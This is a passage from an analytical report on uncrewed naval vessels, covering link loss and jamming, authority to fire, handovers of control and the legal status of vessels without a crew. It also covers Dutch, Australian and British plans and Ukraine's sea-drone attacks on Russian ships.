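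The drone's radar detects a ship 125 nautical miles from the uncrewed vessel. Sailors on the destroyer move the drone closer, study its pictures and compare the ship's radar emissions with those in their library. The tactical action officer (TAO) concludes that it is an enemy frigate and looks for merchant ships nearby. The captain then decides to attack. Because a person has selected this frigate, the Tomahawk counts as a semi-autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

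The order now has to reach the launcher, and the destroyer's ordinary radio may not be enough. The formula that gives a radar's horizon also gives a rough limit for direct radio. With antennas 25 metres high on the destroyer and 9 metres high on the uncrewed vessel, the limit is

4.12 × (√25 + √9) ≈ 33 km,

or 18 nautical miles. The order therefore travels by satellite or through the drone, which at its height can reach the vessel from about 238 km. If the drone carries both the pictures and the order, the enemy can break the whole chain by shooting it down.

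| Step | Who or what acts | What carries the information |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The drone's radar | The drone's link to the destroyer |
| Track | The destroyer's combat system | The same link |
| Identify | Sailors and the TAO | The same link, with enough capacity for pictures |
| Decide | The captain | Voices and screens aboard the destroyer |
| Fire | The uncrewed vessel's computer, on the captain's order | A satellite or the drone |
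| Assess | Sailors, using the drone's pictures | The drone's link to the destroyer |

The order should state the frigate's position, course and time of sighting, the area the missile may search, the number of missiles to fire, and a time after which the order is void. A digital signature lets the vessel's computer check that the order came from the destroyer.

On its own, the vessel may then turn to a safe heading for launch, wait until it is not rolling too much, and reject a missile that fails its self-test. It could reasonably use a second missile if the first never leaves its tube, because the captain's chosen target has not changed. It should not pick a different ship because the frigate has moved, or fire again because its own cameras show no explosion, since software would then be deciding what to attack or whether to attack again.

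The expiry time limits how outdated the order can become. Suppose the sighting is five minutes old at launch and the missile, flying at 500 knots, takes 15 minutes to reach the area. By then, a frigate with a top speed of 25 knots may be anywhere in a circle of about 218 square nautical miles. If jamming delays the order by 20 minutes and the vessel fires when it arrives, the circle grows to 873 square nautical miles. The captain hardly approved a search that large when approving the original one. Recent Tomahawks can receive new instructions in flight, which would help in both cases as long as a link to the missile works.

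Jamming can also block the reply. If the destroyer hears nothing after sending the order, the captain cannot know whether the vessel never received it, or received it and fired. Asking for confirmation does not fully solve this, because each confirmation can also be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain. An expiry time limits how long the uncertainty lasts. If the order lapses after five minutes and the two clocks agree, the captain then knows that no launch can follow and that any missile already in the air will arrive within another 15 minutes. Until then, the destroyer has to keep friendly ships out of the search area and may waste a missile if it fires one of its own.

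### What the vessel does when the link fails

A backup link makes a complete loss of contact rarer, but the Navy still has to decide what the vessel does when every link fails. It can choose from four basic responses or combine them.

| Response | Behaviour | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stays in its area with the launcher locked | Operators know where to find it | An enemy can find, board or sink it |
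| Withdraw | Sails to a rendezvous with the launcher locked | Friendly ships can recover it | Jamming can drive it away, and an enemy can follow it to the fleet |
| Continue | Carries out its last order | Jamming does not stop an attack already under way | Nobody can correct or cancel the order |
| Defend itself | Fires at what its software judges to be an attacker | Capture becomes harder | It may fire on a fishing boat or a rescue craft |

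A vessel that loses contact with its operators can have different rules for steering and firing. A surveillance vessel that follows its planned route for a day without contact risks little more than a collision. Continuing without contact is far more dangerous if the last order was to attack any warship that enters an area. A sensible set of rules would let the vessel keep steering but lock its launcher, and would make it withdraw if contact is not restored within some hours. The vessel could still attack a target that a person had already selected, until the order expires.

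If the launcher locks unless operators keep renewing permission, setting too short a period would disarm the vessel whenever radio contact briefly failed. Suppose the destroyer sends a renewal every minute and each has an independent 50% chance of getting through. The chance that at least ten failures follow a successful message is one in 1,024. The launcher would therefore lock by accident about twice every three days with a ten-minute permission and about once every four years with a 20-minute permission.

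Real failures come in clusters, during storms or when a satellite is out of view, so accidental locking would happen more often than this. The arithmetic still suggests that a navy can tolerate a poor link without leaving a vessel armed for days. However, an enemy who blocks every message can disarm the vessel in 20 minutes. Some officers would consider that unacceptable in a war against a power that is good at jamming, and they could make the permission last longer. They should have to justify every extra hour, because nobody may be able to stop an attack during that time.

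The vessel must also operate when its own side chooses radio silence, as warships often do because an enemy can locate them by their transmissions. A satellite broadcast could renew the vessel's permission without revealing its location, because the vessel would only have to receive it. But the captain would not know whether the vessel had received the message or was still afloat.

### If the controlling ship sinks

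An uncrewed vessel stops receiving messages whether its controlling ship is destroyed or its communications are jammed, so the two are hard to distinguish from the vessel's end. Shephard raised the question of who would take command if the controlling ship were destroyed. Gassler and Trinque told senators that crewed ships would "assure command and control" of robotic systems in the most challenging combat conditions, but crewed ships can do this only if they survive.

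Suppose a destroyer with 96 missiles controls four uncrewed vessels with eight each. If an enemy sinks the destroyer and nobody else can take control of the vessels, the fleet loses the use of all 128 missiles, though 32 of them are still afloat. Spreading missiles over more vessels helps the Navy much less if only one ship can order the others to fire.

When a crewed ship loses its captain, the next officer in line takes command and usually knows what the captain knew. When an uncrewed vessel loses the destroyer controlling it, another destroyer that takes over needs a working link with the right codes, an up-to-date picture of the targets and the ships around them, and authority from the group's commander to use the vessel's weapons. Software could transfer the codes in a second, but the picture may have been lost with the first destroyer, along with the operators of its drones. The Gettysburg's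 crew had spent little time with their strike group when they fired on friendly jets, and an officer who takes over four missile vessels in the middle of a battle may know even less about what is around them.

Control could instead pass to a centre ashore. Trinque described a structure in which Surface Development Group One, a command based in San Diego, supervises the squadrons that operate the Navy's USVs. A shore centre is harder to destroy than a ship, and its staff would know the vessels well. But they would rely entirely on long-distance links and would know less than a crew on the scene about which fishing boats or friendly ships were nearby. They may therefore be better suited to bringing a vessel home than to deciding on an attack.

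Two ships could also try to control the same vessel, for example if the first destroyer had lost only its antennas and regained contact after the second took over. To prevent conflicting orders, the Navy could number each handover and program the vessel to reject any order with a lower number than the latest. The first captain's unexpired orders would lapse at the handover. The safest version would transfer steering automatically but keep the launcher locked until an officer on the second ship explicitly accepted control of the weapons. That might delay firing by a few minutes when there is very little time.

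### Who decides to fire, and what Congress doubts

The Navy says people will decide whether an uncrewed vessel fires. Trinque told the Senate committee that the service would use "local autonomy" without giving up the accountability and clear direction of command at sea. A captain who approves each target would fit that description, but one who approves an area and a type of ship hours in advance, and answers for the results, might also fit it. Gassler and Trinque did not specify in their written testimony which practice the Navy intends.

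Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who led the Navy from 2007 to 2011, would allow an exception for immediate self-defence. An incoming missile may leave no time to message an officer and get a reply. No sailors are at risk, but the vessel may be carrying $10 million or more in missiles that the group needs.

The scope of the exception would depend mostly on the weapon. A gun with a range of 1.5 km can hit only what is already close. An SM-6 can reach an aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away, and before a vessel fired one in "self-defence", its software would have to predict from course and speed that the aircraft was about to attack. The crew of the Vincennes wrongly made that prediction about an airliner a tenth of that distance away. A narrower rule would permit automatic fire only from short-range weapons, and only at objects moving too fast to be boats or airliners. A vessel that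 carried only a missile container could do little to defend itself anyway, because without a link it would lack the radar data to guide the missiles.

Members of Congress have pressed the Navy about delay and about defence. Senator Rick Scott, who chaired the Seapower subcommittee's April hearing, complained that some admirals opposed innovation and said that the Navy had wanted to study medium USVs until 2029 before considering a real programme. By the time of the hearing, Congress had provided $3.6 billion for uncrewed surface vessels. Senator Tim Kaine, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the Navy's answers about protecting its ships from threats on and under the surface were less developed than its answers about threats from the air.

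Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Navy may pay most companies no more than 80% of the contract financing for a medium or large USV until the vessel passes a 720-hour engine test. Another section barred the Navy from building the first MASCs unless its secretary certified that they would have no systems to support people on board. Omitting those systems would have saved money and space, but it would also have made it harder to put a few sailors on a vessel to guard its missiles or take over when the link failed. The section names only MASC, which the Navy cancelled three months later, so it may not apply to the new vessels.

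The draft 2027 defence bill released in May by the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee would stop the Navy from taking delivery of any USVs until it had settled how it would operate and employ them, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Looks To Restrict USV Deliveries Without Navy CONOPS And Strategy*. A delay would frustrate Scott, and a written plan could still leave the firing rules vague. But the questions about lost links and sunken control ships are easier to answer before the first of the 30 vessels arrives, which the Navy expects by the end of September 2027.

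## Ships with a small crew or none: Dutch and Australian plans and the law

The 30 vessels the US Navy has ordered are meant to sail with nobody aboard. The Dutch navy plans to keep at least eight sailors on each of the vessels that will carry extra missiles for its frigates. Australia has said it will put crews on large missile vessels designed to sail without them, while Britain wants some of its future escorts to be uncrewed. A few sailors can repair an engine or lock a launcher. Their presence also settles whether the vessel is legally a warship, which software cannot do.

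### The Dutch support vessels

In *Materieelprojecten* (2024), a letter to parliament dated 24 September, the Dutch Ministry of Defence proposed two support vessels. Their main task is to help the navy's four air-defence frigates, which could run out of missiles if many drones or anti-ship missiles attacked at once. The frigates' long-range missile, an older version of the American SM-2, is going out of production, and its successor doesn't work with their fire-control system. The ministry considered three replacements and chose the Israeli Barak-ER, because the European Aster could not be launched from a container and the Israeli Stunner did not meet all the requirements.

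A support vessel would carry the missiles in containers on its aft deck and follow a frigate at a short distance. The frigate would give the launch command and supply radar data to guide the missile to the target. TWZ's *New Dutch Navy Support Vessels Will Be Missile-Toting Wingmen To Frigates* describes official artwork that shows four containers with six launch tubes each. If the final design matches, one vessel would add 24 long-range missiles to the about 32 that a frigate usually carries.

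The decision to fire a Barak-ER therefore stays on the frigate, which has a crew of about 200 and a full combat system. The sailors on the support vessel have no comparable radar for judging whether a distant aircraft is hostile. The ministry does not explain in its letters whether these sailors could block a launch they thought was a mistake.

The vessels would also carry the Harop, a loitering munition for attacking targets on land. It can fly several hundred kilometres and then circle while an operator on the vessel or ashore looks for the target through its cameras and orders the attack. The Dutch Ministry of Defence promised that there would always be "meaningful human control" over the decision to attack. This phrase is a stronger commitment than the American one about appropriate human judgment, but the ministry did not define it or explain what a Harop would do if it lost its video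 link while circling.

Each vessel needs a basic crew of at least eight. The project adds 28 posts, which leaves 12 for specialists who would come aboard when a mission needs them. If the specialists were split evenly between the two vessels, each would carry 14 people. The ministry wrote that the technology for uncrewed ships was not yet good enough and that it wanted to learn from small crews as a first step.

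In June 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Materieelprojecten* (2025) informed parliament that negotiations with the shipbuilder Damen had not finished and that the navy would buy the weapons before the ships. The ministry signed the weapons contracts with Israel Aerospace Industries in July 2025 and bought additional launchers, according to its *Defensie Projectenoverzicht 2026* (2026). The project's expected completion has slipped from 2027 to 2028, and in May the ministry expected to send its proposal for buying the vessels to parliament at the end of 2026.

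The first containers should arrive in early 2027 and can go on other navy ships with enough deck space. The navy could therefore practise firing one ship's missiles at another ship's command while both have full crews. This would be a safer way to find faults than starting with eight people on a new vessel. Naval Today's *Netherlands approves work on USVs for future ASW frigates* (2026) reported that the Netherlands also approved further work in August 2026 on pairing USVs with its future anti-submarine frigates.

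### Australia's optional crews and Britain's uncrewed escorts

At the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, Sydney* (2024), the government announced six "large optionally crewed surface vessels", each with 32 launch cells, or 192 in total. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) planned to build them in Australia. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said that they could operate uncrewed but that the navy intended to crew them. According to *Australia doesn't need to lead world on drone ships, government says*, an article on the website of Senator James Paterson, the opposition's defence spokesman, Marles also said they would be "exactly based on" a vessel developed in the United States, which he called a "known quantity".

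The US Navy has since dropped that design. Naval News' *Australian Defence Strategy 2026 Spends Big On Submarines, Frigates* reports that Australia still intends to acquire the vessels under its 2026 investment plan. Richard Dunley, a naval historian at UNSW Canberra, doubts that Australia could develop one alone. "I keep expecting to hear that it's dead," he said, as quoted in Defence Connect's *Another one bites the dust*. His colleague Jennifer Parker, a former naval officer, expects Australia to switch to uncrewed medium vessels like the American ones. The government does not appear to have cancelled the project, although Defence Connect treats it as finished.

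Even with a design, an optionally crewed ship is an awkward compromise, because the navy must pay for bunks, a galley and lifeboats as well as automation good enough to run the ship without a crew. Australia is making faster progress with vessels that carry only sensors. In March 2026 it announced that it would expand its fleet of Bluebottle surveillance boats, which were not designed to carry weapons, from 15 to 55, according to Baird Maritime's *Australia steps up reliance on uncrewed surface vessels*.

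Britain's Royal Navy outlined two uncrewed escorts in 2025. The Type 91 would carry missiles, and the Type 92 would hunt submarines. In December 2025, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the navy, said he wanted the first uncrewed escorts to sail with warships within two years. The planned "common combat vessels" would command the escorts, which the navy has not yet ordered.

| Vessel | Crew | Main equipment | Who would order a shot | Status in late 2026 |
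|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch support vessel | At least 8 | Barak-ER and Harop | The frigate for Barak-ER, an operator aboard or ashore for Harop | Weapons on order, vessels still in preparation |
| Australian large optionally crewed vessel | The navy intends to have one, size unclear | 32 launch cells | Unclear | In the investment plan, but the US design is gone |
| British Type 91 | None | Missiles | Presumably a crewed warship | Concept |
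| British Type 92 | None | Submarine-hunting sensors | Presumably a crewed warship, if armed | Concept |

### Why the law asks for a crew

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces and bear the external marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has not joined the convention, but it did join a 1958 treaty with nearly the same definition.

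The wording goes back to a 1907 convention on converting merchant ships into warships. In 1856 the main maritime powers had abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private captains to attack enemy trade, and did not want it to return in another form. If a ship had an officer and a disciplined crew, other states knew which government had sent it and whom to blame for what it did.

In wartime, a warship may attack the enemy, stop a merchant ship and search it for contraband (which lawyers call visit), and capture the ship if the search justifies it. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), which an international group of naval lawyers wrote at the US Naval War College, reserves these belligerent rights for warships and military aircraft. A naval auxiliary, such as a fleet tanker, may defend itself but may not go on the offensive.

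| | Warship | Auxiliary | Equipment of a warship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune from seizure by other states in peacetime | Yes | Yes | Probably, as state property |
| May attack in war | Yes | Only in self-defence | Yes, as the warship's weapon |
| May visit and capture merchant ships | Yes | No | Only as part of the warship's own operation |
| Enemy may attack it in war | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference is small when the target is an enemy frigate, which is a lawful target whoever attacks it. A naval officer who fires from a console ashore is as much a combatant as one at sea. A state that used an auxiliary to sink the frigate would break a rule of naval warfare, but the operators would probably not face punishment for that alone.

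A neutral shipowner who lost a cargo to a vessel without the right to capture it could contest the capture in a prize court, which decides whether the captor may keep a ship or its cargo. Inspecting a merchant ship also requires people to climb aboard and read its papers. A 1936 agreement on submarine warfare forbids warships from sinking a merchant vessel until the people aboard and the ship's papers are safe, unless the vessel persistently refuses to stop or resists search. An uncrewed missile vessel cannot put anyone aboard a merchant ship or take anyone off, and in most circumstances a vessel with a crew of eight cannot either, so both kinds of vessel would need a frigate or a helicopter nearby.

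### Three readings of an empty ship

James Kraska and Raul Pedrozo, two of the lawyers who wrote the *Newport Manual*, have argued that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship if an officer and a disciplined crew control it remotely. The 2022 edition of the US Navy's legal handbook took the same position. This reading fits the purpose of the rule, because an officer ashore can be as answerable as one on the bridge. It fits the word "manned" less well, because in 1982 nobody had reason to apply that word to a ship without people.

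The argument that remote operators count as crew also becomes weaker as the vessel does more for itself. Ten sailors ashore who steer one vessel and watch its engines can reasonably be called its crew. The term is harder to apply to one sailor who glances at ten vessels, or to people who have been unable to contact a vessel for three days. A contractor's employees, whom the US Navy has considered using as operators, are not under military discipline, so they would not count as crew even under a generous reading of Article 29.

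A second approach treats the vessel as equipment belonging to a warship, like its torpedoes or boats. Hitoshi Nasu and David Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, examined whether such a system should count as a warship, a torpedo or a naval mine. If it is a weapon, it needs no crew of its own, because the warship that launches it already has the right to attack. This approach works well for a small boat that a frigate launches and recovers the same evening, but much less well for a vessel that crosses an ocean alone and may receive orders from a different ship each week. Earlier editions of the US Navy's handbook stated that an uncrewed vessel's status did not depend on that of the platform that launched it.

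Under the most literal reading of Article 29, a USV that fails the crew test is an auxiliary. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an older restatement of the law of naval warfare, describes an auxiliary as a vessel, other than a warship, that the armed forces own or exclusively control and use on non-commercial government service. Lawyers who prefer this reading can point out that states included a crew in the definition of a warship, kept it there in 1958 and 1982, and could amend it. But it would be odd if an officer could fire a missile from a destroyer but not fire the same missile at the same target from an uncrewed vessel next to it.

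The remote reading is the most convincing of these for a large missile vessel under close military control, mainly because it keeps an identifiable officer responsible. But no international court has ruled on the question, and an enemy or neutral state has good reason to adopt whichever reading suits it. The Dutch vessels avoid the dispute because Article 29 sets no minimum crew, and a crew of eight that includes a commissioned officer satisfies it.

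### What happened when China and Iran took US drones

On 15 December 2016 the Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship with a civilian crew, was recovering two underwater drones about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese naval vessel that had been following the Bowditch lowered a boat and took one of the drones, a slow, unarmed glider that measures water temperature and salinity. The Americans asked by radio for its return, but the Chinese ship left with it.

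The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" of the United States. China's defence ministry called it an unidentified device that its sailors had examined to protect shipping. Kraska and Pedrozo argued that the seizure violated the law of the sea. China returned the glider five days after seizing it, close to where it had taken it.

Iran gave a similar reason for taking Saildrones in 2022. On the night of 29 August, a Revolutionary Guard ship began towing one of the boats in the Gulf. A US patrol ship, the Thunderbolt, and a helicopter followed, and after about four hours the Iranians cut the boat loose. Three days later, the Iranian warship Jamaran lifted two more out of the southern Red Sea. Two American destroyers confronted it, and the next morning the crew put the boats back in the water with their cameras missing. Iran said the boats had endangered shipping.

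Nobody fired a shot in any of these incidents, and the United States got every craft back. American officials treated the seizures as unlawful interference with government property, not as attacks on the armed forces. But none of the craft was armed, and the Pentagon said the equipment was unclassified. A country that captured a vessel with eight missiles aboard would have much more reason to keep it for study, and the owner would have much more reason to prevent that. The cases are therefore better evidence of how states treat sensor boats than of how they would treat an American missile vessel or a Type 91.

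They also do not prove that a crew prevents seizure. Iran captured 15 British sailors and marines in 2007 and held them for almost two weeks, and in January 2016 it seized two American patrol boats and held their ten sailors overnight. In both cases the captives were the main problem for their governments, which could not threaten force without endangering them.

### Does an empty ship make a war less likely?

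Governments find it easier to show restraint when nobody has died, but the loss of an uncrewed craft can still bring them close to retaliating. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

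Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by putting national security professionals through crisis scenarios in which an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who had lost a drone generally chose milder responses. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint", and it matches what happened in 2016 and 2022. His scenarios involved aircraft, which crash when shot down, but a boarded ship can stay afloat for days, giving both sides time to negotiate or to send more warships.

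But incidents are more frequent with uncrewed vessels, because an enemy is more willing to board them and their owners are more willing to send them close to a hostile coast. The risk of fighting depends on both how often incidents happen and how likely each one is to escalate. If states seized uncrewed vessels five times as often as crewed ones, but each seizure was only a quarter as likely to lead to fighting, the risk would be 25% higher (5 × ¼ = 1.25). If seizures were only three times as frequent, it would be 25% lower. Nobody has good figures for either quantity, so the evidence does not support confident claims that removing crews raises or lowers the risk.

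What an uncrewed ship carries probably matters more than the absence of a crew. If it carries only cameras, there will probably be more petty theft and less bloodshed, which is a good exchange. If it carries missiles, both sides have a reason to fight over it. Its operators may sink it to keep the missiles from an enemy, and if boarders are already on deck, they will be the first people killed in the crisis. Their government may not accept that destroying an uncrewed ship was a cautious act.

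### What eight sailors can and cannot do

Repair is the clearest benefit. Suppose a vessel's machinery has, on average, one disabling failure every 30 days and failures occur at random. The chance of completing a voyage of t days without one is

e^(−t/30),

which for 30 days is about 37%. If a crew can fix four out of five failures, only one disabling failure remains every 150 days, and the chance rises to e^(−30/150), or 82%. Engineers could reach the same figure without a crew by making the machinery five times as reliable, but a spare fuel filter and someone to fit it are available now.

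The benefit against boarders is smaller. With eight people working twelve-hour watches, four are awake at a time, of whom one has to steer and another may be in the engine room. They cannot fight off a determined boarding party, though they can call for help, lock the launcher and destroy its codes before the boarders reach them. Their presence may deter boarders more than their rifles do, because an enemy could take an empty vessel and call it a hazard to shipping, but to take a crewed one it would have to capture or kill members of another country's navy. The American strategist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about the small US garrison in West Berlin, which could not have held the city but whose deaths would have committed the United States to respond. The same commitment makes a crisis more dangerous if deterrence fails.

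A decision-maker on the spot is of limited use in deciding to fire, because most of the information is elsewhere. In the Dutch plan, the eight sailors would not know why the frigate wanted to fire a Barak-ER. If jamming cut them off, they would have no good basis for firing one themselves, and the missile would have no guidance without the frigate's radar. Even with the link down, they could still keep the launcher locked if they saw that an order was an hour old, that a ferry had entered the area or that the launcher had received an unexpected command. An empty vessel can do this only to the extent that its programmers foresaw the situation.

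Authority would best be divided according to what each crew knows. The frigate's captain would approve each target, and the officer on the support vessel could refuse a launch but not order one. For air defence, the officer would have to refuse in advance, for instance by keeping the launcher locked while friendly aircraft are landing, because deliberating over each shot would use up seconds the frigate needs. If the Harop's operator is aboard the support vessel, the operator should have to confirm the target, because the operator has the camera picture and the frigate's crew may not. Losing the video should end the attack.

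The Dutch plan puts people next to two dozen missiles. Naval News' *Netherlands firms up plans for multifunction support vessels* describes the vessels as based on a commercial fast crew supply design, used to carry workers to offshore platforms. Such a boat lacks the armour, spare pumps and damage-control teams that help a frigate survive. After the missile attack on the Stark, the surviving crew saved the ship. A single hit on a support vessel could kill everyone aboard, and an enemy trying to weaken the frigate's defences would have good reason to target the support vessel.

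A commander who knows this will keep the vessel close to the frigate and away from the most dangerous water. That limits the potential loss but gives up one of the main reasons for building such vessels, which was to send missiles into areas too dangerous for sailors. The crew could in theory leave before a battle, as the Australian term "optionally crewed" suggests, but on a literal reading of Article 29, the vessel would then no longer be a warship when it attacked.

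## Sea drones in combat: the Black Sea and Bandar Abbas

Dutch and American planners want a crewed warship within reach of every missile vessel. Ukraine had hardly any warships to spare for that. Russia seized most of Ukraine's navy when it took Crimea in 2014, and early in 2022 Ukrainian sailors scuttled their flagship, a frigate under repair at Mykolaiv, so that Russian troops could not capture it. That autumn Ukraine began sending one-way attack boats, which people steered from consoles ashore, against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. On 12 July 2026, the United States sent three similar boats into an Iranian naval base.

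The American boats went to a stationary dock, while Ukrainian operators have often had to chase ships that were turning and shooting at their drones.

### Steering by video

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, runs the Magura boats, and the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) runs the Sea Baby. The Magura V5 carried out the best-known sinkings. It is 5.5 metres long, cruises at about 41 km/h and can reach 78 km/h, according to Ukrainian figures that Nordot published.

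Daylight and infrared cameras on the boat film the sea ahead. An antenna on the deck sends the picture to a satellite, which relays it to a ground station and on to a control room. The operator there steers the boat with a hand controller, and the command travels back along the same route. A camera a metre above the water has a horizon less than 4 km away. The operator can see a ship's masts from further off but needs other sources, such as aerial drones, satellite images or intercepted radio signals, to find the ship. Close to the target, the operator can pick the part of the hull to hit, such as the stern with its propellers and rudders, or a hole that an earlier boat made.

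The delay in this loop limits how accurately the operator can aim. Starlink satellites, which Ukraine's early boats used, orbit at about 550 km, and a radio signal covers that distance in two thousandths of a second. Video compression and the operator's reaction take longer. If the whole loop takes one second, the boat travels 22 metres in that time at 78 km/h, while a ship crossing its path at 15 knots moves 8 metres. The missile corvette Ivanovets was 56 metres long, so an operator who aimed at its middle could be a second late and still hit it.

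The operator of a sea drone chooses one vessel, watches it until impact and can turn the drone away, as a helicopter crew can with a laser-guided missile. This is unusually close control for a weapon that works hundreds of kilometres from its operators, but it lasts only while the operator has the drone's video feed.

### Three sinkings and the evidence for them

Russian officials seldom confirm ship losses, and Ukrainian agencies have strong reasons to exaggerate them, but the evidence is good for three ships that Magura boats attacked in early 2024.

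| Ship and date | Ukrainian claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missile corvette Ivanovets, 1 February | Several boats sank it off western Crimea | Video from the boats shows repeated hits, a large explosion and the ship going down |
| Landing ship Tsezar Kunikov, 14 February | Boats blew open its left side and sank it near Alupka | Video shows the ship burning and leaning heavily, but Russia did not confirm the loss at the time |
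| Patrol ship Sergei Kotov, 5 March | Boats sank it near the Kerch Strait, killing at least 7 sailors and wounding 27 | Video shows explosions, and Russian military bloggers acknowledged the loss |

Video from an attacking boat is better evidence of a hit than of a sinking, because the picture ends when the boat explodes, but other boats nearby filmed what followed. The casualty figures for the Sergei Kotov are less well supported. Bukvy's *7 Russian sailors killed and at least 27 wounded* takes them from HUR, which had no way to count the dead aboard.

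Totals are harder to check. Defense One's *Why the US can't copy Ukraine's robot navy* credits Ukraine with sinking at least eight Russian warships in 2023 and 2024. HUR claims nine vessels destroyed and five damaged for Group 13, the unit that operates its Maguras. Neither figure comes with a list of ships, and HUR's excludes anything the SSU's boats sank. HUR also called the Sergei Kotov the 26th of the fleet's vessels that Ukraine had destroyed, but that count includes ships destroyed by missiles, such as the cruiser Moskva.

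The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Russia moved most of its Black Sea Fleet ships from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, on the eastern shore, after Ukrainian attacks on the Crimean base. This move is the best independent sign that the attacks succeeded. Sea drones were only partly responsible, since Ukraine also used cruise missiles, one of which hit the fleet's headquarters in September 2023.

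### Boats that shoot at aircraft

Russia used helicopters and jets to hunt the boats, so Ukraine put missiles on some of them. In May 2025 HUR announced that a Magura-7 had shot down a Russian fighter, and its director, Kyrylo Budanov, then claimed that the total was two, both Su-30s. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian maritime drone shoots down Russian fighter jet in ‘historic strike’* (2025), several military analysts on Telegram backed the report of the first jet. The evidence for the second is thinner. If the reports are right, this was the first time a naval drone had destroyed a combat aircraft.

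The missiles home on infrared radiation, mainly engine heat. They don't need radar, so a boat of this size can carry them, but they cannot distinguish a fighter from an airliner. HUR has not explained how its operators identified the jets, though Russia had closed the nearest civilian airports, which made the task easier. In the Gulf, an operator of the same boat would have to distinguish airliners from fighters, as the crew of the Vincennes failed to do, using a small video picture instead of a cruiser's radar.

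### The submarine at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025 the SSU announced that an underwater drone called Sub Sea Baby had caused "critical damage" to a Kilo-class submarine in Novorossiysk. The Black Sea Fleet said the attack had damaged no ship or submarine (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). Both sides released video. Kyiv Post reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, accepted the Ukrainian account the same day, citing satellite data.

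A day later, sharper pictures showed a broken corner of the pier beside the submarine. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* (2025) took this as apparent but inconclusive support for Russia's denial. Some observers put the blast less than 65 feet (20 metres) from the stern, according to The War Zone's *Aftermath Of Ukraine’s Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025). A near miss could still have damaged the submarine, because water hardly compresses and so carries the shock of an explosion well, and a submarine's rudders and propeller are at the stern. Knowing the size of the warhead would help settle whether it did, but Ukraine has released few details of the drone.

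The submarine had not left its berth by 19 January 2026. Radio Free Europe compared images from 24 December and 19 January, according to The Insider's *Russian submarine attacked by Ukrainian drones in Novorossiysk*. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show Russian sub still hasn't moved* (2026) identifies the submarine as the B-271 Kolpino and treats its immobility as evidence against the Russian denial. This evidence is only moderately strong, because Russia uses these submarines largely as floating launchers for cruise missiles and can leave one in port for long periods. Russia had also closed the harbour entrance with barges and booms two days after the attack, according to UNITED24 Media's *Which Sub Ukraine Hit*, which cites a Crimean partisan group.

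Suppose a badly damaged submarine would certainly have stayed put for those weeks, while an undamaged one had a 50% chance of doing so. If both possibilities had seemed equally likely beforehand, the submarine's staying put would raise the probability of serious damage from one half to two thirds, which is not enough to confirm it.

A submerged drone is harder to control remotely than a surface boat because radio waves at the frequencies that carry video barely penetrate seawater. It has to trail an antenna or a cable, come up for instructions, or steer itself. According to NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine*, the naval analyst H I Sutton concluded that the drone would have had to make a sharp, precise turn inside the harbour to reach the pier. It is not publicly known whether a person steered the drone through that turn or it followed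 a stored route. A stored route could have been enough, because the submarine was tied up at a known pier.

### Tankers, and boats that carry other drones

Ukraine has since used its sea drones against the tankers that carry Russian oil under foreign flags. In late November 2025, Sea Baby drones hit two empty tankers, the Kairos and the Virat, on their way to Novorossiysk. Hvylya's report relied on SSU sources, but Turkey confirmed the essentials when its rescuers took the crew off the burning Kairos. In July 2026 the SSU announced a hit on the stern of the tanker Blue near Yalta, and a week later it claimed hits on two more, the Banda and the Louise 1. Russian aircraft had machine-gunned and bombed the approaching drones without stopping them, according to the Ukrainian account in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's spy service and navy team up* (2026).

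These operators can use video to find the right ship by reading the name on its stern, but video doesn't settle whether the ship is a lawful target. The Banda sails under Liberia's flag and the Louise 1 under Panama's, and both have civilian crews. The SSU argues that every such tanker is part of the Russian war effort because its cargo pays for the fighting. The US Navy's legal handbook includes a version of that argument for exports that sustain a war, but many lawyers and governments elsewhere reject it. Someone above the operator judged the ship a lawful target before the boat left harbour, and a better link to the boat would not make that judgment sounder.

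Maguras also launch other drones. HUR says they have launched small explosive drones at Russian positions ashore in Crimea, and in a 2026 test one released an interceptor that hit a target drone, according to Militarnyi's *Magura Naval Drone Becomes Carrier for Interceptor Drones* (2026). An operator may then depend on one link to the boat and another to the aircraft it has launched.

Two other attacks on the naval base at Novorossiysk belong only loosely to this campaign, because the accounts of them don't make clear that any of the weapons came by sea. RBC-Ukraine's *Novorossiysk hit as Ukraine targets two Russian warships with drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces claimed a hit on the frigate Admiral Essen there in May 2026. President Zelensky announced a larger attack on the base in August.

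Ukraine is moving to submersible drones for its most important targets, according to The Maritime Executive. They are harder to see and shoot at, but they don't provide the continuous picture that operators of surface boats rely on.

### How jamming leads to autonomy

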